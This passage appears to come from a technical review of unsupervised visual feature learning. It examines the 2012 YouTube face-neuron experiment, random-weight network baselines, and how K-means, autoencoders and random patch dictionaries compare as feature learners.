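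It has its own weakness, though, because the positives all show an upright figure in the middle of the image, while the negatives are random pieces of street. A unit that responds to any tall object in the centre might do well without distinguishing a person from a lamp post. A linear filter could exploit this only partly, because a pedestrian may be lighter or darker than the background. A pooling neuron squares its inputs, so it is unaffected by that difference.

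Results from Keller and colleagues suggest that random negatives are easy to tell from pedestrians. They trained a supervised pedestrian detector using random crops as negatives, ran it on street scenes without pedestrians, added its false alarms to the training set as negatives, and repeated this. At a detection rate of about 60%, the added negatives reduced false alarms by a factor of 14. Streets therefore contain many things that a detector trained on random crops mistakes for pedestrians. The 76.8% measures how well a unit separates pedestrians from typical pieces of street, and its score against these lookalikes could be much lower.

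Framing could also have made learning easier, because people usually point the camera at their subject. Coates and colleagues addressed this in their 2012 clustering work by training on small patches cropped at random positions and scales. They estimated that far fewer than 0.1% of the patches contained a well-framed face, yet some units still became selective for faces, so they concluded that framing was not the source of the selectivity. This makes framing an unlikely explanation for the 2012 network too, although the two systems differ. The confound in the test images remains, because Coates and colleagues took their labelled faces from the same news collection.

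### What the rival learners lacked

Le and colleagues compared complete systems that differed in much more than the learning rule. The K-means images had a twenty-fifth as many pixels as the full frames. The autoencoders used a different kind of unit, and the paper mentions neither pooling nor contrast normalisation in them. An earlier version of the paper says that Le and colleagues tried these algorithms while developing their own, so they may not have planned a controlled comparison.

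Without normalisation, the network's lead over the best rival falls from 9.2 to 6.0 points on faces, from 5.6 to 0.6 on bodies and from 6.1 to 0.8 on cats. Nearly all of its advantage on bodies and cats thus depends on the normalisation layers, which have no trainable weights. The network keeps a clear lead without them only on faces, and pooling or the difference in image size could account for some of that lead.

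The small images are probably not the main reason K-means did badly, because Coates and colleagues found face units in even smaller patches, 32 by 32 pixels, using two levels of K-means. The table is therefore evidence about one layer of K-means applied to pixels, and much weaker evidence about clustering as a way to learn features.

Normalisation matters less to the comparison with random weights, because both networks use it. Even without normalisation, the trained network beats the normalised random network by 11.5 points on faces, 5.3 on bodies and 3.3 on cats.

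### Repeating the experiment

The paper gives one score per method and no spread over training runs. With 37,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 82% is 0.2 points, so the choice of test images adds little noise. Different starting weights or a different order of training images might change the score more. Le and colleagues trained versions with different window sizes and numbers of filter maps, and face accuracy changed only slightly. This is some evidence that the face unit did not depend on one lucky run, but it does not cover the rival methods or the other concepts.

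In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated the main experiment with graphics processors. Their system could train a billion-parameter network on three machines in a couple of days. The network they tested had about 1.8 billion parameters and the same sequence of filtering, pooling and normalisation as the 2012 network. They trained it one stage at a time, on 10 million YouTube thumbnails instead of random frames.

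The face test used 13,152 faces from the same news collection and 48,000 pictures from ImageNet, weighted to match the proportions in the 2012 experiment. The researchers also trained a network with 11.2 billion parameters.

| Best unit in | Faces | Upper bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" (no unit) | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| Random network | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| 1.8-billion-parameter network | 88.2% | 80.2% | 73.0% |
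| 11.2-billion-parameter network | 86.5% | 74.5% | 69.4% |

Training raised the score over the random network by 23.4 points on faces, 15.4 on upper bodies and 8.2 on cats. The gain on faces was larger than before. The random network had almost no useful units, whereas the 2012 random network had gained 2.2 points on faces. The 2013 paper does not explain this difference. It also does not describe the body and cat images, so only the face scores are closely comparable with the earlier ones.

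The replication makes it very unlikely that the face unit was an accident of one training run. But it was not fully independent, because Andrew Ng co-wrote both papers and Quoc Le helped with the second. It also paired news photographs with ImageNet in the same way, so it has the same confound. The replication included no linear filters, rival learners or face-free training sets, so those comparisons still come only from the 2012 paper.

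Surprisingly, making the network about six times larger, along with some changes to the filters, lowered its scores by 1.7 points on faces, 5.7 on upper bodies and 3.6 on cats. Coates and colleagues found that extra nonlinear steps and a lot of tuning improved the scores slightly. They also found that training all the stages together made the network better at its training objective, sparse reconstruction of images, but did not improve the detectors.

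These shifts show roughly how far a best-unit score can move when the design changes. For all three concepts, the 2012 gaps between trained and random networks, and between trained networks and linear filters, are larger than the corresponding shifts. The 5.6-point lead over the best rival on bodies is no larger than the corresponding shift, so different settings might have erased it.

### A random start for object recognition

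Le and colleagues also compared trained and random weights on a task that uses the whole network. They first trained a network without labels on YouTube and ImageNet images, then added classifiers on top and trained everything with ImageNet's labels. As a control, they trained the same network with the same labels, starting from random weights.

On a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, the previous record was 9.3% accuracy. The network reached 13.6% starting from random weights and 15.8% with the unlabelled training first. The paper's abstract presents the rise from 9.3% to 15.8% as a relative improvement of 70%, but two-thirds of that rise came without unlabelled training. On an older version with about 10,000 categories, the network scored 16.1% without the unlabelled training, below the record of 16.7%, and 19.2% with it.

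## Networks with random weights

The untrained network in the 2012 experiment detected faces poorly; its best unit scored 67.0%. But three years earlier, random weights had nearly matched trained ones at recognising objects. In *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) passed photographs through one layer of random filters, pooled the outputs and trained a linear classifier on the result. The classifier averaged about 53% accuracy on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 object categories. Training the filters too, first on unlabelled images (pretraining) and then with labels (fine-tuning), raised this only to 54.2%.

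In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) called this result anomalous and looked for an explanation. They found that filtering followed by pooling can make a unit selective even when the filter is untrained.

### Why a random filter can be selective

A square-pooling unit slides one small filter f across its window, computes a weighted sum at each position, squares the sums and adds them up:

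p(x) = Σᵢ (f ∗ x)ᵢ²

Here x is the part of the image inside the window, ∗ is convolution (the sliding step), and i runs over the positions. Saxe and colleagues proved that the unit responds most to a sinusoid, a regular pattern of light and dark stripes, even though its random filter looks like noise.

Their theorem assumes circular convolution, in which a filter that runs off one edge of the window continues from the opposite edge. It compares all inputs with the same energy, meaning the same sum of squared values. For an n-by-n window and an energy of 1, the strongest response comes from

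x[m, s] = (√2/n) cos(2πmv/n + 2πsh/n + φ)

where m and s are the pixel's row and column. The vertical and horizontal frequencies v and h are the pair that is strongest in the filter. The phase φ, which sets where the stripes fall, can take any value. The theorem excludes filters whose strongest component is uniform brightness, because the best input for those is a uniform image.

The proof treats the input and the filter as sums of waves. Let X(ω) be the amount of frequency ω in the input and F(ω) the amount in the filter. Convolution multiplies these amounts frequency by frequency, so with suitable scaling the response is

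p(x) = Σ_ω |F(ω)|² |X(ω)|²

The values |X(ω)|² add up to the input's energy. If that energy is 1, the response is a weighted average of the values |F(ω)|². It is highest when all the weight falls on the largest value, so the best input contains a single frequency. Moving the stripes changes only their phase, which doesn't affect |X(ω)|, so the response stays the same.

A window of four pixels in a row is enough to show this. The arbitrary filter (2, 1, −1) has |F(ω)|² values of 4 for uniform brightness, 10 for one full wave across the window and 0 for alternating pixels. All four inputs below have an energy of 4.

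| Input | Filter outputs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 16 |
| One wave (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4, 2, −4, −2 | 40 |
| The same wave, shifted (−1, 1, 1, −1) | −2, 4, 2, −4 | 40 |
| Alternating (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

An input with the filter's own shape, (2, 1, −1, 0), produces a response of 36 when scaled to the same energy as the wave. A linear filter without pooling would respond most to that shape, but the pooling unit responds more to the wave.

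Real networks usually apply a filter only where it fits entirely inside the window. Saxe and colleagues proved that a sinusoid is then nearly the best input. For a k-by-k filter and any input x with an energy of 1, some sinusoid satisfies

p(x_sin) ≥ p(x) − 4k³‖f‖²/n

The difference comes from filter positions near the edges, which matter less as the window grows. But the response can never exceed k²‖f‖², so the bound is informative only if the window is more than four times as wide as the filter. This excludes the paper's own illustrations, which use 6-by-6 filters in 20-by-20 windows. The evidence for small windows is numerical. Jarrett and colleagues had searched for the input that most activated each unit, and often found waves whose exact position made little difference.

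### How much the architecture contributes

To test whether convolution matters in practice, Saxe and colleagues compared networks that used the same random filter at every position with networks that used a different random filter at each one. They did this for 11 architectures with different filter sizes, pooling sizes and spacings. The test images were NORB-mono and CIFAR-10-mono, greyscale versions of NORB (photographs of toys) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories).

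Removing convolution lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points on NORB-mono and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10-mono. Without convolution, the random networks still did significantly better than a linear classifier on raw pixels, which scored 72.6% and 28.2%. The theorem therefore explains only part of their success. Squaring and pooling presumably help even when the filters differ.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the 2012 network, because Le and colleagues gave every position its own weights. Before training, a pooling neuron in that network combines 25 unrelated filters. Their strongest frequencies will usually differ, so the neuron should be less selective than the unit in the theorem. The networks without convolution are a closer match to the 2012 network.

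Saxe and colleagues then trained the same 11 architectures, first without labels and then with them, using a pooling-based learning method that Le and others had published in 2010. Training improved every architecture. On CIFAR-10-mono, the best trained network scored 59.5% and the best random one 53.2%. The trained network beat raw pixels by 31.3 points, and the random network beat them by 25.0 points, or 80% as much.

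Many trained networks did worse than random networks with a different architecture. Architectures that scored higher with random weights also tended to score higher after training, which suggested that researchers could choose an architecture without training every candidate. Testing one architecture on CIFAR-10-mono took 28.1 hours with training and one hour without. Training only the three architectures with the highest random-weight scores would still have found the best trained network on both datasets. The researchers also used random weights to choose the first layer of a deeper network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.6% with hand-picked settings to 73.1%.

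On NORB itself, a network with random weights scored 95.2%. The trained network whose settings it used had scored 96.1%, but the comparison isn't exact because the random network had 48 sets of filters instead of 16. Saxe and colleagues recommended that researchers report random-weight scores alongside trained ones, to separate the architecture's contribution from the learning algorithm's. They also advised averaging over several random draws, since scores for the same architecture can vary widely between draws.

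### Good together, poor alone

On the 2012 face test, training accounted for about 87% of the gain over always answering "no", but in the CIFAR-10-mono comparison it accounted for only 20% of the gain over raw pixels. The two studies used different tasks and baselines, and they also evaluated the network differently. For the face test, Le and colleagues scored each neuron alone and kept the best, while Saxe and colleagues trained a classifier on all the units together for CIFAR-10-mono.

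Suppose two equally common classes form clouds of points in a 400-dimensional space. The clouds spread equally in every direction, and their centres are 4 standard deviations apart. A detector that measures position along the line between the centres classifies about 98% of points correctly.

A random linear unit measures position along a random direction instead. In 400 dimensions, the separation between the class averages along that direction is typically only 1/√400, or one-twentieth, of the full separation. The averages are then 0.2 standard deviations apart, and the unit's accuracy is 54%. The best of 10,000 such units would reach about 65%.

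Yet any 400 of these units together almost certainly retain all the information in the original 400 coordinates. Their outputs are 400 different mixtures of those coordinates, and a linear classifier can find weights that undo the mixing. With enough labelled examples, it would get back to about 98%.

The untrained network in 2012 may therefore have kept the information about faces even though its best neuron scored low. A classifier trained on all its neurons might have scored much higher, but Le and colleagues did not report one. The gap between the trained and untrained networks is good evidence that training concentrated this information in a single neuron.

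Linear probes on a whole layer can score highly even when the network is untrained, so a high score alone is not evidence of learning. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examines a network trained to generate molecules. Probes predicted chemical properties from its activations, but across 32,054 molecules, an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of the trained network on every property. For drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586, and for molecular size and weight the untrained copy scored slightly higher. The probes were using information that the input format and the architecture already supplied.

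Predicting activations from features, instead of features from activations, can distinguish a trained network from a random one. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) uses small networks whose inputs depend on two hidden numbers. In wide networks, a linear probe recovered those numbers from random activations as well as from trained ones. But the two numbers explained nearly all of the variation in a trained network's activations and only about 20% in a random network's. The random network also represented many other combinations of the input, which the probe did not use.

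Pooling many random units can also fail, especially when the test images differ from the training images. *Challenging the Classical View* describes a readout trained on an untrained network's responses to faces from two viewpoints and tested on a third. The readout identified facial expressions with about 16% accuracy, close to chance, and people's identities with 6% to 14% accuracy, depending on the layer.

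### Untrained networks as a benchmark row

In self-supervised learning, a network trains on a task whose answers come from the images themselves, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated. Researchers then freeze the network and train a linear classifier on each layer's activations. Tables of these results usually include a row for an untrained network.

*A critical analysis of self-supervision* (Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2019) added an intermediate case. They trained AlexNet to recognise rotations using either ImageNet's 1.28 million images or a single large photograph, which they cropped, tilted and recoloured to make the same number of training images. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where guessing scores 0.1%.

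| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| Rotations, one photograph | 19.9% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 27.6% | 21.9% |
| Rotations, 1.28 million images | 18.8% | 31.7% | 38.7% | 38.2% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet labels | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

The random network scores more than 100 times the chance level at every layer, so comparing a trained network with chance would greatly overstate what it had learned. The random network's accuracy peaks at the second layer and then falls, while accuracy with label training rises with each layer. The gap grows from 7.7 points at the first layer to 36.4 at the fifth. Most of the benefit of training also appeared above the first layer in the 2012 results.

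The single photograph serves a similar purpose to the face-free training set of 2012, because it separates the effect of training on any natural image from the effect of training on a varied collection. One photograph produced 90% of the gain from rotation training at the second layer but only 35% at the fifth, so the deeper features depended much more on many different images.

In *Unsupervised Learning by Predicting Noise*, Bojanowski and Joulin (2017) gave each image a random target point, trained the network to map the image to its target, and periodically swapped targets between images to get a better match. A multi-layer classifier on AlexNet's last convolutional layer scored 12.0% with random weights, 36.0% with the full method, and 26.4% when the targets were never swapped. So 60% of the gain over random weights came from training towards targets unrelated to the images' contents.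 One likely reason is that the network had to map different crops of an image to the same point, which favours features that change little under cropping.

Random features can also be a starting point for learning. Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, grouped the outputs of an untrained AlexNet with K-means, trained the network to predict each image's group, and repeated the two steps. This raised the accuracy of a linear classifier at the fourth layer from 16.3% with random weights to 39.8%.

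Caron and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning can hide the benefit of earlier training. They tested networks on PASCAL VOC, a smaller set of labelled photographs, and reported average precision, a score related to the area under the precision-recall curve. With the convolutional layers frozen, the random network scored 29.0 and the clustering-trained one 70.4. When they fine-tuned every layer, the scores were 61.9 and 73.7. The gap shrank from 41.4 points to 11.8 because the random network's convolutional layers had now learned from labels. Fine-tuning from random weights is a useful control for pretraining, but it doesn't measure what random weights can do without training.

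The untrained network did especially badly at finding other photographs of the same building. This task ranks images by how similar their features are, with no trained classifier to reweight the units. The untrained network scored 6.9 on photographs of Oxford and 22.0 on photographs of Paris, compared with 61.0 and 72.0 after clustering-based training. The result fits the 400-dimension example, in which random units work well only if a classifier can learn how to combine them.

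### Which random network to compare with

An experiment with random weights still involves several choices. Saxe and colleagues found that the shape of the random distribution made no difference to accuracy as long as it was centred on zero. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) reports similarly stable results for untrained vision transformers, a newer type of image network, on a benchmark of cell images. Recall stayed between 0.17 and 0.20 whatever the network's size, the size of its image patches or the layer used. When results are this stable, one random network can represent many, but the 2011 results show that this isn't generally true.

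How researchers process the activations can even decide which network scores higher. Neuroscientists compare networks with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures, and some have reported that untrained networks match or beat trained ones in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) traces one such result to how the researchers normalised the responses. The analysis that favoured the untrained network mostly reflected how strongly each image activated the network overall. A regression on the full set of activations favoured the trained network in both collections of brain scans.

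*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 79 untrained architectures and finds that they share features far more than expected by chance. The shared features differ strongly from those of trained networks. Agreement between separately built networks is therefore weak evidence of learning unless it exceeds the agreement between untrained ones.

Training can also leave a layer less useful than random weights. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports that, when 80% of the training labels were corrupted, one type of probe did better on a randomly initialised AlexNet than on the trained one. A trained network that does worse than its random baseline may therefore still have learned something, but something unhelpful for the test.

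### Face units without training

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) reported in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* that an untrained network contains individual face detectors, which whole-layer results don't establish. They argued that a basic form of face selectivity could exist before visual experience, as some studies of infant animals suggest.

One study tested AlexNet with random weights on greyscale images of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. The classes were matched for brightness, contrast, size and position, so units could rely less on simple cues than with the mixed photographs of 2012. A unit counted as face-selective if its responses to 200 faces were significantly higher than its responses to 200 images from each of the other classes (p < 0.001). In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units met this criterion.

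Chance cannot explain that number, even though Baek and colleagues did not correct for the number of units. A single comparison would let through about 22 unrelated units by chance, and requiring units to pass every comparison would let through far fewer. Tests with smaller samples are less reliable. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) examines units that seem to respond to particular numbers of objects. With the images from an earlier study, 12.8% of units in an untrained network passed as number-selective, compared with 9.6% in a trained one. The paper attributes the apparent selectivity in untrained networks to too small a sample.

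However, a unit can pass the face test without being a good detector. With 200 images per class, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation is statistically significant. If the outputs follow bell curves of equal width, a unit that barely passes would separate faces from hands with about 57% accuracy. Many units may do better, but the count of 250 includes any that barely pass.

Baek and colleagues also found that the units responded more to whole faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to non-face images when the faces came from four image sets not used to select the units. A classifier using 465 face-selective units detected faces in new images about as well as one using the whole layer. But units selective for other objects could also support face detection, so that result doesn't show that the network has specialised face units. The paper describes no new non-face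 images to go with the faces from the four outside sets, so differences between collections could account for some of the stronger response to faces, as they could in 2012.

The untrained network also had units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including gazania flowers. Categories whose images formed tight clusters in the network's responses tended to have more of these units. Baek and colleagues concluded that simple, distinctive shapes are more likely to produce selective units, and that faces may be one example among many. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* applies a similar test to nine object categories, such as monitors, beds and chairs, and also reports selective units.

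The effect of training on the face units depended on the training images. Adding a labelled category of faces to the full ImageNet training set made the units more selective and improved face detection, even though fewer units passed the test. That result is unsurprising, because the added faces came from the study's own images. After training on 500 ImageNet categories without recognisable faces, the units were less selective than in the untrained network, and face detection got worse. In the 2012 experiment, by contrast, the network trained without detected faces still beat random weights, by 72.5% to 67.0%. That network learned to reconstruct its input, whereas AlexNet learned to classify objects and may have discarded information about faces that didn't help with classification.

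Two studies from 2026 used stricter tests and found no robust face units in untrained networks. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, looked for units that preferred faces, bodies or scenes to every other category with a t-statistic above 7, then checked those units on a separate set of images. All 36 trained networks contained units that passed, but none of the 20 untrained networks did (four architectures with five random draws each). Lowering the threshold to 3 produced some candidates in untrained networks, but their preferences did not hold up consistently on the new images.

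The stricter threshold alone would remove the weak units that Baek and colleagues counted, so the failure on new images is the more important finding. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found the same problem with a threshold close to the one used in 2021. They selected units that preferred faces to both objects and scenes, with p below 0.001 for each comparison, and tested them on two other image collections that contained both faces and non-faces. In eight self-supervised networks, the selected units in the final stage, which made up 3.6% of the units there, kept their preference. The preference disappeared in an untrained network with the same architecture and in units from the earlier stages of the trained networks, so training alone was not enough to make a unit's preference for faces reliable.

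## Autoencoders and K-means as rival feature learners

The choice of training algorithm may matter little, even when training clearly improves a network's units. In 2011, Coates and colleagues ran every algorithm inside the same system and found that K-means could beat autoencoders at recognising objects. The 2012 experiment suggests that the choice matters a lot, because its best K-means and autoencoder units trailed the main network by more than nine points on faces. But the 2011 results show more clearly what the algorithm itself contributes, since the rest of the system stayed the same.

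### One pipeline for every learner

Their main test was CIFAR-10, whose colour pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels. The system works as follows.

1. Cut random 6-by-6 patches from the training images, ignoring the labels. Each patch is a list of 108 numbers.
2. Subtract each patch's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which removes differences in brightness and contrast. Then whiten the patches (explained below).
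3. Give the patches to a feature learner, which returns a function that turns any patch into K numbers.
4. Apply that function at every position in an image. A 32-by-32 picture has 27 × 27 = 729 positions.
5. Add up each unit's outputs within each quarter of the image, which leaves 4K numbers.
6. Train a linear classifier on those numbers, using the labels.

Only the learner in step 3 changes from one run to the next.

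Whitening transforms the patches so that their values are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If two neighbouring pixels, a and b, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their shared brightness, (a + b)/√2, has variance 1.9 and their contrast, (a − b)/√2, has variance 0.1. K-means compares patches by squared distance, so without whitening, shared brightness would count 19 times as much as contrast on average. Whitening rescales both to variance 1, so an edge between the two pixels can affect which centroid is nearest.

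Two of the learners were a sparse autoencoder and a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a network trained to assign high probability to patches like those in the data. Both compute g(Wx + b), where g is a sigmoid. For K-means, Coates and colleagues tried two ways of turning the centroids c₁, …, c_K into features. Hard coding switches on only the nearest centroid's unit:

f_k(x) = 1 if c_k is the nearest centroid to x, and 0 otherwise

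Triangle coding compares each distance with the average distance μ(x):

f_k(x) = max(0, μ(x) − ‖x − c_k‖)

Take the input (2, 1) and three centroids. The distances average (1 + 2 + 6)/3 = 3.

| Centroid | Distance from (2, 1) | Hard code | Triangle code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (4, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 7) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If the input moves to (2, 2), the hard code stays at (1, 0, 0), but the triangle code becomes about (2.41, 0.18, 0). Triangle coding therefore records how close the input is to several centroids while still setting about half the units to zero.

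A triangle unit is almost the same thing as a neuron. Denil (2012), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, uses squared distances and centroids w_k of length one. Then ‖x − w_k‖² = ‖x‖² − 2w_k·x + 1, and subtracting this from its average over all centroids gives

f_k(x) = 2 max(0, w_k·x − λ(x))

where λ(x) is the average of w_i·x over the centroids. This is a linear filter followed by a threshold that adjusts to the input. K-means and an autoencoder can thus produce units of nearly the same form, and the remaining difference is how they learn the weights.

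### Design choices against learning algorithms

With whitening, 6-by-6 patches and 1,600 features unless stated otherwise, the test accuracies on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 37.3% |
| K-means, hard coding | 68.6% |
| Sparse RBM | 72.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% |
| K-means, triangle coding | 77.9% |
| K-means, triangle coding, 4,000 features | 79.6% |

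The autoencoder and the RBM compute their features with the same formula, so the one-point difference in accuracy between them comes from how they learned their weights. Changing only the coding of K-means raised its accuracy by 9.3 points, from below both networks to above both. The highest score, 79.6%, beat all previously published results on CIFAR-10, including 78.9% from a two-layer convolutional network.

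Other design choices had large effects. Applying the features at every second position (a stride of 2) instead of every position (a stride of 1) lowered accuracy by at least three points, and a stride of 4 lowered it by at least five. An RBM with a stride of 2 did about as well as hard K-means with a stride of 1. All the algorithms generally improved as the number of features grew from 100 to 1,600.

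Whitening was crucial for K-means, but its effect on the autoencoder and the RBM was ambiguous. Whitening helped the RBM considerably with only 100 features, but the advantage disappeared with more. A comparison on raw patches would therefore have underestimated K-means much more than its rivals. K-means centroids from whitened patches looked like small, sharp edges, very similar to the filters the networks learned.

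The learners scored almost the same on NORB, a dataset of toy photographs. The autoencoder and hard K-means both scored 96.9%, the RBM 96.2% and triangle K-means 97.0%. Coates and colleagues concluded that most of this performance came from the structure of the system. An untrained network's score of 95.2% on NORB, reported in the previous section, supports this conclusion and leaves little room for one learner to beat another.

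### Dictionaries made of random patches

The earlier 2011 comparison changed the encoding along with the learning method. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, varied the two separately. They treated a feature learner as a dictionary, which is a set of filters, plus an encoder that uses the dictionary to turn a patch into features. They then paired each dictionary with several encoders, regardless of which encoder it normally came with.

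Some dictionaries came from training. Others contained random numbers, or patches copied at random from the training images. Every dictionary had 1,600 filters, all scaled to length one. The encoders included three of particular interest:

- One active filter: keep the response of the best-matching filter and set the rest to zero. This is close to hard K-means coding.
- Sparse coding: find the code s that minimises ‖Ds − x‖² + λ‖s‖₁, where D is the dictionary. The computer has to solve this problem separately for every patch.
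- Soft threshold: compute max(0, d·x − α) and max(0, −d·x − α) for each filter d, with a fixed threshold α.

The table gives cross-validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, at the best settings for each pair.

| Dictionary | Its usual encoder | One active filter | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 70.5 | 65.8 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Random patches | 76.0 | 70.1 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
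| Sparse autoencoder | 74.8 | 68.8 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| Sparse RBM | 74.1 | 69.5 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| Clustering similar to K-means | 71.4 | 71.4 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| Sparse coding | 77.9 | 70.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Matching pursuit, up to 10 active filters | 75.3 | 70.7 | 79.0 | 79.4 |

The autoencoder beats K-means by 3.4 points when each uses its usual encoder, but trails it by 2.2 points when both use the soft threshold. The filters are the same in both comparisons, so a ranking of complete algorithms can be the reverse of a ranking of the filters they learned.

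The random patches are an especially useful control. With the soft threshold, the best learned dictionary scores 6.2 points more than random weights, but copying patches from the training images achieves 4.9 of those points, or about 80%. Someone who compared the best dictionary only with random weights would attribute all 6.2 points to learning, even though most of the gain requires only a sample of the data. On the CIFAR-10 test set, random patches scored 79.1%, the clustering dictionary 79.4% and matching pursuit 80.1%. Increasing the clustering dictionary to 6,000 filters raised its score to 81.5%, a larger gain than any of these learning algorithms achieved over random patches.

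Coates and Ng's explanation is that a dictionary only needs to cover the space of patches roughly evenly, so that some filter lies close to any input. In *Pooling-Invariant Image Feature Learning*, Jia, Vinyals and Darrell (2013) formalized this idea by treating a small dictionary as an approximation to an ideal one that contains every patch in the data. Research on approximating large matrices had already shown that a uniform random sample works well and that clustering works better, which fits clustering's small lead over random patches. Coates and Ng expected learning to matter more in small dictionaries, where each filter has to cover more of the space.

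Denil's analysis helps explain why the soft threshold competes with sparse coding. A standard algorithm for sparse coding with non-negative codes starts with every entry of the code at zero and improves it step by step. If the step size is 1 and the error term is ½‖Ds − x‖², the first step gives exactly max(0, d·x − λ) for each filter d, which is the soft threshold.

The shortcut doesn't always work as well. On Caltech-101, with only 30 labelled images per category, random patches scored 72.6% with sparse coding but 64.3% with the soft threshold. With the soft threshold, even random numbers did better than the patches, at 66.6%. The inputs were hand-designed image descriptors instead of pixels. Coates and Ng then varied the number of labels on CIFAR-10 and found sparse coding much better than the soft threshold when labels were scarce, and about equal when they were plentiful.

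### Later tests of random patches

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) used a similar one-layer system, with up to 60,000 randomly chosen image patches and a modern training procedure for the classifier, and reached 86.7% on CIFAR-10. The dictionary of patches needed to come from natural images, but hardly mattered otherwise. Replacing the patches with random noise lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. In a smaller version with 2,048 patches, training the dictionary with labels changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, and taking the patches from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 lowered it by 0.4 points.

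Hard K-means coding probably does badly because it keeps only one unit active, not because its outputs are binary. Thiry and colleagues also used a binary code, but switched on the nearest 40% of the dictionary instead of one entry. A smoother code with graded values improved accuracy by only 0.2 points.

*SimNets* (2014) reports that, with the triangle code, updating the K-means centroids using labels did not improve accuracy, even on the training images. The paper suggests that triangle coding works so well because K-means already finds very good centroids for it.

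A learned layer can also perform worse than a random one. *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (2022) compares ways of training a single convolutional layer without labels on CIFAR-10, with a linear classifier on top. A method based on hard competition between units scored 62.7%, compared with 63.9% for random weights and 71.1% for soft competition.

Learned filters sometimes work better than random patches, however. *Pre-Warm* (2026) tests dictionaries as starting values for a network's first layer. Random patches brought no significant improvement on any colour dataset. K-means centroids helped on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of house numbers, and a dictionary based on principal components (the directions in which patches vary most) helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A first layer usually has far fewer than 1,600 filters, so these results may reflect the small-dictionary case in which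 Coates and Ng expected learning to matter.

### A face detector built from clusters

All these experiments score a classifier that uses every unit at once, so they don't show whether clustering can produce a single unit that detects a face. Coates and colleagues tested this in 2012 by building a two-level system from K-means and a second clustering method.

They downloaded thumbnails of 1.4 million YouTube videos, shrank them to 128 by 96 pixels and converted them to greyscale. From these they cut 57 million patches of 32 by 32 pixels at random positions and scales. Most showed clutter or parts of objects. Far fewer than 57,000 patches (0.1%) showed well-framed faces.

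The system has four layers, two of filters and two of pooling.

1. Divide each 32-by-32 patch into 16 tiles of 8 by 8 pixels. Learn 6,400 filters from such tiles with a version of K-means that compares directions, and take the absolute value of each filter's response.
2. Form 128 groups of similar filters. For each group and tile, keep only the largest response. This describes the patch with 128 × 16 = 2,048 numbers.
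3. Run the same K-means method on these lists of 2,048 numbers to learn 150,000 second-level filters.
4. Group similar second-level filters and again keep the largest response in each group.

The grouping method starts from one filter chosen at random and adds any filter that is close to one already in the group. For filters a and b of length one, the distance is √(2 − 2a·b), which is 0 for identical filters and 1.41 for perpendicular ones. At the first level, the limit for joining was 0.3. Filters much further apart can still share a group if a chain of similar filters connects them, such as filters for the same edge at gradually shifting positions. The group's output then stays high as the edge moves. The L2 pooling of Le and colleagues has a similar purpose, but they fixed the groups in advance and training adapted the filters to them.

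The large number of second-level filters matters because faces are rare. With 150,000 clusters, the average cluster holds 380 patches, so a few thousand faces could fill several clusters of their own. With 1,600 clusters, the average cluster would hold about 36,000 patches, and most faces would probably share a cluster with other round, bright objects.

Coates and colleagues tested individual units on tens of thousands of faces, including shifted and rescaled copies, and several hundred thousand other images. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve.

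| Detector | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Best K-means unit trained directly on 32-by-32 pixels | 64% |
| Linear filter trained with labels | 77% |
| Best second-level unit | 86% |
| Best second-level group | 80% |

The best second-level unit beat a linear filter trained on half of the labelled images, although the unit was learned without labels. Groups of second-level units responded to faces at more positions and sizes than single units did. The best group scored lower than the best single unit but still ranked among the top ten in the network. Coates and colleagues suspected that the test images varied too little to show the full benefit of grouping.

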